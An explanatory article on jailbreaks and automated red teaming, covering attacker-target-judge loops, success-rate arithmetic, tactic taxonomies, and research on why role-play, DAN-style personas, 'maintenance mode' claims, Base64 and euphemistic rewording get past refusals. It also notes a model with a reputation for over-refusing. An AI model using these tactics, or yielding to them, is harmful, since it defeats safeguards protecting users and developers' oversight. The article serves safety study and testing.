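# Role-play and euphemism as jailbreak tactics, and how attacker instructions steer automated red teaming

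## What are jailbreaks and automated red-teaming systems?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini refuse some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose that asks the model to play a character or presents the request as part of a story.

Automated red teaming means testing a model's safeguards with software that writes jailbreak prompts, sends them to the model and scores the replies. A second language model usually writes the prompts, following a person's instructions. Those instructions often name tactics to try, so they affect which weaknesses the test can find.

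### Refusal training and its gaps

A language model first learns to predict text, which does little to teach it to refuse requests. Refusal comes from later training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did this training. Paid workers held open-ended conversations with a model and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn, they saw two possible replies and marked the more harmful one. The researchers used these pairs to train a separate preference model to predict which reply people would find less harmful. They then trained the chat model to produce replies that the preference model scored highly. The scoring also rewarded helpfulness, since a model can be harmless by refusing everything.

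The model learns a tendency to refuse from examples, not from a complete list of what to refuse, and that tendency can fail on wording unlike the examples. Even so, Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained this way became harder to break as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while plain models of the same sizes showed no such trend.

"Refusal" here means any reply that withholds the harmful part, even if it isn't a flat no. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved from refusal-based training to a method it calls safe-completion, which it describes as safer and more helpful. SC Media reported that GPT-5 had gone through about 5,000 hours of red teaming, and that at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken it anyway.

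Safeguards have improved since, though unevenly. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two withstood the attacks and the other two were each jailbroken for under $300.

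Developers try to find the gaps before anyone else does, a practice called red teaming. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the name to US military simulations of the 1960s that tried to anticipate Soviet threats. For example, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity group, access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release in November 2026. With the outer safeguards switched off, an early variant rarely refused biology requests meant to test its refusals, unlike earlier pre-release models. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every one of them, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

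Variants with the outer safeguards on had refused throughout. Those safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that monitor a conversation and can block an unsafe answer. Developers often test the model without them to see how well its training alone prevents unsafe answers. A jailbreak that works in a published test may therefore not work on the product customers use.

### A chatbot with a secret recipe

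A harmless stand-in makes the tactics easier to see. Suppose a restaurant sets up a practice chatbot. Its developer writes a system prompt, a block of text that the model reads before anything the visitor types and that sets out its job and its rules. This one tells the chatbot to talk about food and to keep the recipe for the house soup secret. (The parallel with a real refusal is loose, because a developer trains the serious refusals into the model and does not leave them to a system prompt. It is close enough to show what a tactic looks like.)

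Suppose a visitor asks the chatbot directly what is in the soup, and it declines. The visitor might then ask it to answer as the grandmother who invented the soup. This is role-play, because the visitor is asking for the same information from a character. Or the visitor might ask for a short story that follows the cook from pot to pot on a busy night in the restaurant's kitchen. This is fictional framing without a persona, because the chatbot keeps its own identity. Many prompts combine the two.

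Euphemism changes the vocabulary but not the situation. The visitor avoids the words "secret" and "recipe" and asks what the kitchen usually keeps in stock on soup days. Most people would recognize the real question at once, but a filter that searches for the word "recipe" would miss it.

### Attacker, target and judge

A person could try these approaches one at a time, but an automated system divides the work. The attacker model writes test prompts, the target model is the one under test, and the judge decides whether the target's reply is harmful, or in this case whether it reveals the soup recipe. The judge may be another language model or a simpler classifier, and it makes mistakes. For example, it could accept a confident but invented recipe as the real one.

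*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle in four steps. In the soup example, the attacker's goal is the recipe, and it first proposes a prompt, perhaps the one with the grandmother. The target replies that the recipe stays in the family. The judge then scores the prompt and reply, here giving a zero. Finally, the prompt, reply and score go back to the attacker, which uses them to write a new prompt, perhaps moving the grandmother into a story. The loop stops when the judge reports a success or the limit on attempts is reached. The attacker sees all its failed attempts, while the target receives each prompt with no record of the earlier ones.

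An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's replies, while a static attack applies the same transformation to a request regardless of them. Developers test with both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written against older models, and separate results on attackers that probe the new model over several turns and adjust as they go.

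The cycle needs only black-box access, meaning the tester can send prompts and read replies, as a customer can. With white-box access, the tester can also see the model's internal numbers and calculate which changes to the input would push the output in a chosen direction. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) treats the level of access as one of the main ways attacks differ. White-box searches can take a great deal of computation, and the prompts they find often contain strings of gibberish. Chao and colleagues gave one such method about 256,000 queries for each requested behaviour. Their own attacker averaged between 10 and 56 queries per success, depending on the target, excluding targets where it never succeeded. Role-play and euphemism suit black-box testing because they consist of ordinary sentences,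 which language models are good at writing.

The attacker also has a system prompt, called the attacker instructions. It states the goal and the format for the answer, and often includes tactics and worked examples. The tactics make up the strategy list.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate (ASR), which can be counted per attempt or per request. If an attacker makes 100 attempts to extract the soup recipe and one works, the ASR is 1% per attempt but 100% per request, because the recipe was the only thing requested and the attacker got it.

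Published success rates also differ in whether they count attempts or requests. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, counted attempts. Their half a million machine-written questions drew 18,444 offensive replies from a chatbot, a rate of 3.7%. Chao and colleagues counted requests, giving their attacker up to 90 tries at each of 100 harmful behaviours and requiring only one success. The attacker succeeded on 88% of the behaviours against Vicuna, an open model, and on none against Claude 2.

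The arithmetic behind the gap is simple. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that comes to about 10% for ten tries and about 60% for ninety. For 392 tries it is 98%, a figure that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out for a reason. An earlier paper had reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model, but had allowed itself 392 sampled replies per request and the rival one. (An adaptive attacker's tries are not independent, so for such systems the formula is only a rough guide.)

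Chouldechova and colleagues then ran a test that casts more doubt on claims about clever tactics. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from an existing benchmark, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the model's sampling set to be highly random. The model complied at least once for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original benchmark had scored 88% on that model. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different judges and many of the supposedly harmful requests were mild (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps). Still, a tactic that needs 50 tries should succeed more often than sending the plain request 50 times, and many papers do not check whether it does.

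So an ASR means little without the number of attempts. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards around half the time when they had 10 attempts. OpenAI's adaptive tests measure the defender's success instead, and a model facing *n* attempts succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

### From shared personas to attacker models

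Machine-written tests slightly predate the famous jailbreaks. Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published theirs in February 2022, arguing that hand-written tests cost too much and cover too little. They tested a chatbot that ran on a hand-written prompt, so they looked for offensive replies rather than ways to get past refusals. Manual testing continued that year, when Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 paid workers. About 50 of those workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so even a large human effort can reflect the habits of a few people.

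After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, the public began to swap jailbreak prompts. The best known, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, asked the model to play an AI without rules. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared over the following year on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collecting websites and in open datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted these jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts reached success rates of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

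In 2023 researchers began using attacker models to write jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues published their system in October. It was inspired by social engineering (manipulating people into giving up secrets), and its instructions to the attacker included role-play as one approach. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) followed in December. Automated red teaming has since grown much larger in scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the automated search for universal jailbreaks before that release used more than 700,000 GPU hours, and that further automated red teaming would run continuously during deployment.

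### Why the attacker's instructions matter

More computing power produces more prompts, but not necessarily different ones. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker to seek out offensive replies, its success rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%. But it kept returning to one weakness, and 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. Perez and colleagues could also steer the attacker towards a topic with a single sentence of instruction, and they cautioned that a clean result was evidence of low risk only on the kinds of prompt tested.

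Instructions can similarly narrow a search without any training. An attacker's search space is the set of prompts it could write, weighted by how likely each one is given its instructions and history. A tactic that the instructions don't suggest remains possible, but it may be so unlikely that the attacker runs out of budget before trying it. An attacker told only about role-play could send the restaurant's chatbot a thousand prompts about grandmothers and head chefs without success. Its report would then show no vulnerabilities, even though the chatbot would have answered anyone who asked about the shopping.

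## Which tactics do attacker instructions recommend?

Attacker instructions tend to recommend the same few tactics under different names. These tactics change how a request is presented, but not what it asks for. For example, a visitor who wants the soup recipe from a restaurant's chatbot can change the role the chatbot is asked to play, the fictional setting, the reason given for asking, the wording or the format of the message.

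*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared 44 schemes for grouping these tactics and found that no two divided them the same way. The schemes' labels matter because people copy them into attacker instructions and use them to report which tactics succeed.

### What each tactic changes

Role-play changes who answers, and fictional framing changes the setting, which can be a hypothetical or a game as well as a story.

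Persuasion gives the model a reason to answer. The visitor could claim that the head chef has approved the question (authority), argue that diners with allergies need to know (logic), or write that the soup tastes of home (emotion). *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng et al., 2024) lists 40 such techniques under 13 broader strategies.

Euphemism changes the wording, and so does paraphrase, which may only rearrange the sentence or swap in synonyms.

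Other tactics change the form of the message. The visitor could write the question in a cipher, split it into innocent-looking pieces for the chatbot to join, or ask the chatbot to fill in the blanks on a stock sheet.

These tactics overlap, since a persona such as the grandmother who invented the soup usually implies a setting, such as her kitchen. Either the visitor or the chatbot can take on a role. Damianakis and Psounis count it as persuasion when the visitor claims to be the head chef, and as role-play when the visitor tells the chatbot to be the head chef. They draw a similar line between real and invented purposes. Wanting the recipe for a cookery course counts as a reason, while wanting it for a scene in a novel counts as a change of setting. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) puts both purposes in the same family because both make the request look harmless.

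Some tactics are harder to classify. The visitor might tell the chatbot that it is now in maintenance mode and its usual rules are off. Giarrusso and colleagues call this privilege escalation and treat it as a separate family, while Damianakis and Psounis class it as a change of setting, like a story. The visitor might also start by asking about onions and work towards the full recipe over several messages. Giarrusso and colleagues call this "data poisoning", a term that more often means tampering with a model's training data. Damianakis and Psounis class it as social engineering, because each answer makes the next one harder to refuse.

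### Where the lists come from

The early lists of tactics came from prompts people had already written. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues sorted jailbreaks into ten patterns of three types. Pretending gives the model a role or an imaginary situation. Attention shifting turns the request into a different task, such as translating or continuing a text. Privilege escalation claims that the model has special permissions. Yu and colleagues later found ten patterns of their own in 428 prompts from the internet and grouped them into five categories.

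An attacker model may need more detail than a list written for human readers provides. In *RedAgent*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an automated system in which one model plans the attack and another writes the prompt. They found that most studies lacked the detailed descriptions and examples such a system needs, so they adopted Zeng and colleagues' 40 persuasion techniques, which came with full definitions and examples. Good documentation can therefore be enough to get a tactic onto an attacker's list, whether or not the tactic works better than the alternatives.

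Xu and colleagues also collected 45 strategies from technical reports and publicly shared prompts, and grouped them by how much the attacker may edit. The attacker should barely change a static template such as DAN. For a syntax-based technique, it applies a set operation, such as splitting words. For a persuasive technique, it can write something new for each request. An attacker can learn from these groups how to use a tactic, but not why it might work.

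Other systems use much shorter lists. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of their attacker's instructions, one each for role-play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) uses ten styles fixed in advance, including role-play, hypotheticals, emotional manipulation, slang and misspellings.

More recent lists have a more systematic basis. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, written for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) searched academic databases and public code collections for attacks described between 2015 and 2025. They kept a category only if they found a real attack that belonged in it. This guards against invented categories but limits the list to attacks that someone has already tried and written up in English.

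Damianakis and Psounis derived the six classes of their taxonomy, PIAtlas, from theory. They held the request fixed and asked which other parts of a message could sway a model. They identified the instruction itself, its apparent source, how readable it is to a filter, the reason to comply, the situation, and the form demanded of the reply. These classes now contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. They then checked the classes against the 1,488 categories in the 44 older schemes. About half (779) matched at least one class, and the rest described other things, such as the attacker's goal or how the message reached the model. No category required a seventh class, which is some evidence that six are enough, although Damianakis and Psounis did the matching themselves.

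A classification of attacks can also be built into the attacker. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to relabel public jailbreak datasets by type of attack, type of harm and subject area, then trained a smaller model on about 100,000 of the relabelled examples. The smaller model's instruction has a slot for the type of attack, so a tester can request persuasion in one run and another type in the next. Any mistake in the labels would carry over into what the smaller model writes when a tester requests the mislabelled type.

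### One prompt under five schemes

Suppose a homesick visitor asks the restaurant's chatbot to speak as the grandmother who invented the soup and to tell the story of the day she first made it. The prompt has a persona, a story and an emotional reason. Its label depends on whose definitions one applies:

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the grandmother goes |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pattern of the prompt | Pretending |
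| Xu and colleagues | How freely the attacker may edit | Persuasive technique if written afresh, static template if copied |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | How the prompt gets past safeguards | Impersonation and fiction, plus persuasion |
| Maple and colleagues | Dominant way of manipulating the prompt | Overt carriers, if the role-play dominates |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Part of the message that changes | Scenario framing, social engineering and instruction manipulation |

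*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the weakness in a model's training that they exploit, so two role-play prompts could fall into different groups.

The MLCommons scheme is the strictest of the five. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) lists four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. The "perturbation" family covers small changes to the text, including euphemism, and "encoding abuse" covers ciphers and unusual formats. "Overt carriers" are open attempts to override the rules, including role-play. "Composition and ordering" covers the arrangement of a prompt's parts, such as a harmless scene placed around a harmful request. Each prompt gets exactly one label, for its dominant mechanism. The original version of the scheme left out prompts with no dominant mechanism, which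 might include the homesick grandmother prompt.

These differences affect what a reader concludes from a result. Suppose a team tries 100 variations on the homesick grandmother and ten succeed. The ten successes count toward both role-play and persuasion under Giarrusso and colleagues' scheme, but only toward role-play under the MLCommons scheme. Although the prompts and replies were identical, only the first set of results would give someone writing attacker instructions a reason to include persuasion.

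Maple and colleagues make a good case for giving each prompt a single label. If one prompt can count in several categories, a benchmark looks broader than it is, and its results become hard to compare between releases. But attackers combine tactics. When Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks, allowing several labels each, only 38% fell into a single class.

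That figure makes combinations look more common than they are. Nearly every template (99%) is labeled as instruction manipulation, which covers even a plain command, so a template with two labels is usually a command plus one tactic. About 77% of the templates had one or two labels, and under a quarter clearly combined tactics. This suggests that a single label would describe most prompts adequately but would hide the mix of tactics in a large minority.

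(Damianakis and Psounis study prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions that an application or its user has given a model. The soup chatbot fits this definition, since its secret depends on a system prompt. They left out collections of harmful requests that test only a model's own safety training, so their percentages may not hold for jailbreaks in general.)

### Popularity and success in a student challenge

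The tactics people choose also depend on what they are attacking. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 templates from a competition in which people tried to get instructions past the defences of a simulated email assistant. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of the templates and social engineering in 67%, but personas and fiction appeared in only 4%. People chose very different tactics when they attacked a chatbot directly in a challenge that Giarrusso and colleagues ran at Sapienza University of Rome.

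The challenge had 48 participants from a master's course, each with a two-hour session. Their target was Minerva-7B, a small open model trained on Italian and English text, and they wrote mostly in Italian. There were nine tasks. Three were to draw out gender bias, ethnic bias or private information. Another three were to get physically harmful information, other harmful information or invented facts. The last three concerned the system prompt: breaking an arbitrary rule in it, revealing a hidden word and extracting parts of the text. (These are close relatives of the soup recipe.)

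The students produced 1,364 dialogues, with an average of about three adversarial prompts in each, and 185 of them succeeded (13.6%). The researchers labelled every dialogue by hand with all the techniques they saw in it. Many dialogues therefore count in more than one row here:

| Family | What the attacker does | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants false premises or bad examples, or escalates gradually | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
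| Impersonation and fiction | Assigns a role, tells a story or gives a harmless-sounding context | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Gives a reason to comply | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in distracting or complicated material | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets another instruction against the safety rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special permissions | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
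| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the wording or form | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Automatic attacks | Reuses trigger text that earlier studies found by computer search | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Excluding goal conflict, impersonation and fiction was by far the most popular family of tactics, appearing in 51.0% of all dialogues. Dialogues that used it succeeded 15.1% of the time, more than double the rate for direct requests. The 668 dialogues without it succeeded 12.0% of the time, or 13.1% excluding the 110 direct requests. A gap of two or three percentage points could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Popularity is therefore a poor guide to how much a tactic adds, since this family appeared in most of the successful dialogues largely because the students used it so often.

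The ranking of the other families is also uncertain. Data poisoning's lead over impersonation rests on 34 successes, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Attempts to break the arbitrary rule succeeded 48% of the time, so a family could score several points higher just because students used it more on that task. The ranking also depends on the classification scheme. Gradual escalation, which belongs to the highest-scoring of the seven families, is not in the MLCommons taxonomy, which covers only single-message attacks.

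Individual techniques varied more than the families did. Role-play appeared 331 times in combination with other techniques, and in 240 of those cases the student asked the model to play another AI. DAN prompts, which mix fiction with conflicting instructions, succeeded in 7 of 22 dialogues. When students used only one technique, it was most often benign context framing, which presents the request as research or another acceptable activity. It was also the only technique to succeed at least once on all nine tasks. A list that includes only "role-play" would omit it, although Giarrusso and colleagues count it in the same family.

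Euphemism is harder to judge from these results. It falls under encoding and obfuscation, which had the lowest success rate of the seven families (9.4%), but that family also includes ciphers, misspellings, rare languages and text hidden in code. A 7-billion-parameter model may fail to understand some of these, so the family's low rate is weak evidence about euphemism, which keeps the request in ordinary language.

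Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could use their taxonomy, on 91 successful dialogues from the tasks that did not involve the system prompt. With the taxonomy in its instructions, GPT-5 recognized 78.0% of them as jailbreak attempts, up from 65.9% without it. It was much worse at naming the techniques responsible. Even with the taxonomy, it identified on average only 26% of the technique families that the human annotators had marked, compared with 22% without it. Damianakis and Psounis had far better results with their own classes. On a sample of 300 templates, a language model's labels agreed almost perfectly with the first author's. Their task was easier because the model only had to find tactics visible in the text and quote the words that showed them, while GPT-5 had to work out which tactics were about to succeed.

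## Why do role-play and euphemism sometimes get past a refusal?

Researchers don't fully understand why a new framing or a milder word can get past a refusal. Most start from two hypotheses in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The first, competing objectives, is that a prompt sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers fewer forms of language than the model understands, so a request in an unfamiliar form may get an answer when the plain version would not. Competing objectives applies mainly to role-play and mismatched generalisation mainly to euphemism, but neither fits perfectly.

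### Two explanations from 2023

A chat model learns to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but Wei and colleagues looked for prompts that make them conflict. One of their attacks told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. That instruction is harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. In ordinary text, people who have just agreed to something seldom refuse in the next sentence, so the most likely continuation is an answer. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another attack, which banned the usual wording of a refusal, stopped working when they reversed the rules and encouraged the model to apologise.

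Their clearest example of mismatched generalisation was Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols. Large models learn to read Base64 from their training text, but their safety training probably includes few requests written in it. A model can therefore understand a harmful request in Base64 without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested attacks built on both ideas against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 requests drawn from the developers' own red teaming and another 317 written by GPT-4. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the developers. (A success was any on-topic answer, whether or not it was accurate.)

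This is good evidence that the two ideas help people design attacks, but weaker evidence that they explain why attacks work, because an attack can succeed for a reason its designer didn't have in mind. The swapped greeting and the reversed rules are better evidence for the explanation, because each changed only one element. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called the pair a hypothesis and described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. The pair remains in use, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from it to examine whether tactics that fail separately can succeed together.

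Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from the training goals themselves, and a larger model understands more forms of language, which widens the gap between what it understands and what its safety training covers unless that training broadens too. The UK's AI Security Institute has since jailbroken every system it tested, but some newer ones took far longer, so safety training can apparently narrow the gap, though it hasn't closed it.

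### Role-play as a conflict between instructions

Wei and colleagues use the DAN persona as an example of competing objectives. The prompt gives many instructions for playing the character and asks the model to start its answers with the character's name. Following instructions and writing plausible text both favour staying in character. The soup recipe works the same way. A grandmother describing the day she invented the soup would not normally stop to cite the restaurant's confidentiality policy, so a model trained on stories will give that line a low probability.

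This conflict can't be the whole explanation, because DAN has stopped working even though models still follow instructions. *Rewrite to Jailbreak* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a DAN prompt on AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests. The prompt succeeded on none of them against a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and on about three against Llama 2 7B, while the plain requests succeeded on about two against each model. The best shared jailbreak prompts of 2023 had reached a 95% success rate on GPT-3.5. Its safety training had probably come to cover prompts like DAN by the time of the later test. If so, the original weakness was partly a failure of safety training to generalise to such prompts.

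Role-play also fits mismatched generalisation, since harmful requests rarely appear in bedtime stories. Both explanations suggest that giving a model a role should make it easier to jailbreak, or at least no harder, but a study from August 2026 casts doubt on that.

### Ordinary roles can raise or lower the risk

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated attacks against each model with no role assigned, then sent the same text to that model again, changing only the role in its system prompt. These were everyday roles that a business might assign, and none of them mentioned safety.

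They tested seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, mainly on 50 requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge. They set the sampling temperature to zero so that a change in the result would come from the role and not from chance. They used three existing attack methods: Chao and colleagues' attacker model; LAA, which uses the probabilities that the target assigns to possible next words; and AutoDAN, which has white-box access and repeatedly varies human-written prompts.

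Park and colleagues tested five roles, each describing a personality based on one of the "Big Five" traits. No request succeeded under any of these roles without an attack, but adding a role could greatly increase an attack's success rate. Against Llama 2 7B, the LAA attack succeeded on 2% of requests with no role and 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. The same description added only four percentage points to the success rate of Chao and colleagues' attack and nothing to AutoDAN's. Roles could also make attacks less successful. AutoDAN's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% with no role to 2% under the most protective of the five.

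At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack. That sounds more impressive than it is. If each personality were equally likely to raise or lower the rate, at least one of the five would raise it about 97% of the time. The size and direction of the changes are more informative. Under LAA, all five personalities made Llama 2 7B easier to jailbreak, and all five made Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B harder. (The two newer models started at 88% and 90%, so they had little room to get worse.)

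Park and colleagues then tried 15 role prompts that users had shared in a public collection, including a translator and a maths teacher. The success rate with no role was 14%, the same as for Llama 2 13B under LAA in the main experiment. A "philosophy tutor" role raised it to 64%, while a "performance engineer" role, which is about speeding up code, lowered it to 4%. Out of 50 requests, successes rose from 7 to 32 with the first role and fell from 7 to 2 with the second, so there is much stronger evidence for the rise than for the fall.

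The researchers found that neither the type of role nor the surface content of its prompt readily explained the direction. Perhaps a philosophy tutor discusses anything while an engineer sticks to code, but an explanation like that is easy to think of after seeing the result and would need testing on new roles.

The effect of a role is not random either. For Llama 2 13B under LAA, GPT-4o wrote ten paraphrases of each personality description, and the five traits kept the same order. Openness still gave attackers the highest success rate and agreeableness the lowest. However, wording made a difference too:

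| Personality in the system prompt | Success rate, original wording | Average over ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38% | 46.8% |
| Neuroticism | 22% | 36.8% |
| Extraversion | 18% | 34.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 14% | 20.0% |
| Agreeableness | 6% | 18.4% |
| No role | 14% | – |

The paraphrases averaged 6 to 17 points higher than the originals. For agreeableness, the original wording made the model safer than it was with no role, but the paraphrases on average made it less safe. Someone who tries a persona in only one wording therefore learns little about the persona.

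Park and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers, taken just before it wrote its first word, to predict whether the attack would succeed. The classifier scored about 0.97, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and 0.89 on the user-written roles, which it had not seen in training. A role therefore seems to move the model closer to refusing, or further away, before the reply begins. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show that the internal numbers cause the outcome.

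Competing objectives do not easily explain why some roles made attacks fail, because those roles add instructions too. Park and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over unevenly between contexts. This is a version of mismatched generalisation, but it doesn't let us predict which roles will be weak. Unlike in a typical role-play jailbreak, the role in their experiment came from the system prompt, and the attacks were not written to exploit it. An adaptive attacker can do better than these averages by keeping only the roles that help.

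### Euphemism and trigger words

Wei and colleagues list synonyms alongside ciphers as ways to exploit mismatched generalisation. Unlike Base64, a euphemism is ordinary English, which safety training covers heavily. The explanation therefore works for euphemisms only if the model has learned something narrower than refusing harmful requests in English. It might, for example, have learned to refuse requests that contain certain words, much like a filter that searches for "recipe".

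In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026), of the data-labelling company Labelbox, argue that today's models have roughly this problem. They first examined the public datasets used to test refusals. They found that AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, are full of what they call triggering cues, including words for crimes and phrases in which the writer openly mentions not wanting to get caught. They point out that real attackers rarely reveal their intent this openly.

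AdvBench is also repetitive. Golchin and Wetter measured how similar its requests were to one another and did the same for an equally large set of school maths problems. At one threshold, only about 11% of the AdvBench requests counted as unique, compared with 94% of the maths problems. Even at the more lenient threshold they used in their experiment, removing near-duplicates cut the dataset from 520 requests to 207. A model could therefore score well on much of AdvBench by detecting a few stock phrases.

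To test this, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request so that it implied the harmful purpose without stating it. They then sent the original and the rewrite to ten models. GPT-5.1 also served as the judge. It received a description of the original purpose, and it counted a reply to a rewrite as a success only if the reply was both unsafe and usable in the real world. These are the average success rates across the ten models:

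| Dataset | Requests | Original wording | After one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

Success rates rose sharply for every model. On AdvBench, they rose from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Golchin and Wetter note had a reputation for refusing too much. A model that reacts to surface wording could easily refuse harmless requests and still answer harmful ones. When the rewriter could use its failed attempts to try again, success rates reached 90% to 100% on all three datasets within a few rounds.

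Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse largely because of triggering cues, and that tests built on these datasets overstate how safe the models are. The results support the second claim well, since a model that refuses 96% of blunt requests but 12% of indirect ones is less safe than the first figure suggests.

The claim about triggering cues is less secure because the rewrites replaced alarming words with neutral ones and also moved real people and institutions into invented settings, such as the world of a game. The main results don't separate the effect of euphemism from that of fictional framing, so the fictional setting could account for much of the increase. Golchin and Wetter also couldn't inspect the models' training data. Their method, based on public datasets, worked on every model they tried, and from this they infer that developers rely on similar cues. A useful further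 test would put alarming words into harmless requests. If models refused those as well, the words themselves would be the more likely cause.

Huang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of wording. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to restate refused requests more tactfully, without adding a persona or a story. Over 20 rounds, they trained the model further on the versions that worked best. On AdvBench, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 86.5% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and to 75.4% against Llama 2 7B, both of which are old models. These figures reflect many attempts at each request, so they are not comparable with Golchin and Wetter's results after a single rewrite.

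Huang and colleagues also paraphrased the prompts before sending them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the success rate barely fell, from 86.5% to 86.2%. The attack depended on a softer way of asking, which survives a paraphrase, rather than on an exact string of words, as some white-box attacks do.

They also took a version of Llama 2 with little safety training and taught it to refuse AdvBench requests. This cut the success rate on three other datasets from 60% to 18%. When they taught it to refuse the reworded requests instead, the rate fell to 12%. More varied wording in training produced broader refusals, as mismatched generalisation predicts, though training on the blunt originals was enough for most of the reduction.

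### Would a reasonable reader have answered too?

Milder wording can make a question ambiguous enough that a sensible person might answer it too, so some of these successes may not be failures to recognise a harmful request. A visitor who asks what the kitchen keeps in stock on soup days could be a supplier, or a diner with an allergy. If the chatbot replies that the kitchen keeps onions and carrots, it has answered a fair question and revealed nothing secret, and a judge would be wrong to score the reply as a jailbreak.

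If the chatbot lists every ingredient with its quantity, it has given away the recipe, however innocent the question looked. Training it further to spot suspicious questions would not help much, because this question doesn't look suspicious. The chatbot would have to check what its answer reveals.

The ambiguity account fits some of Huang and colleagues' results. A few of their published rewrites turn a request for instructions into a general question about how a crime works, which an encyclopedia might answer. On some of the datasets, verbs of study and investigation became more common after rewriting. Their scoring could count such rewrites as successes, because it required only that the reply contain none of 49 typical signs of refusal and that the rewrite score at least three out of five for similarity to the original. A three meant only that the two requests were related and shared some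 elements, though average similarity was above 3.8 when they used the trained attackers on other models. They also rated a reply's harmfulness against the rewritten request, not the original.

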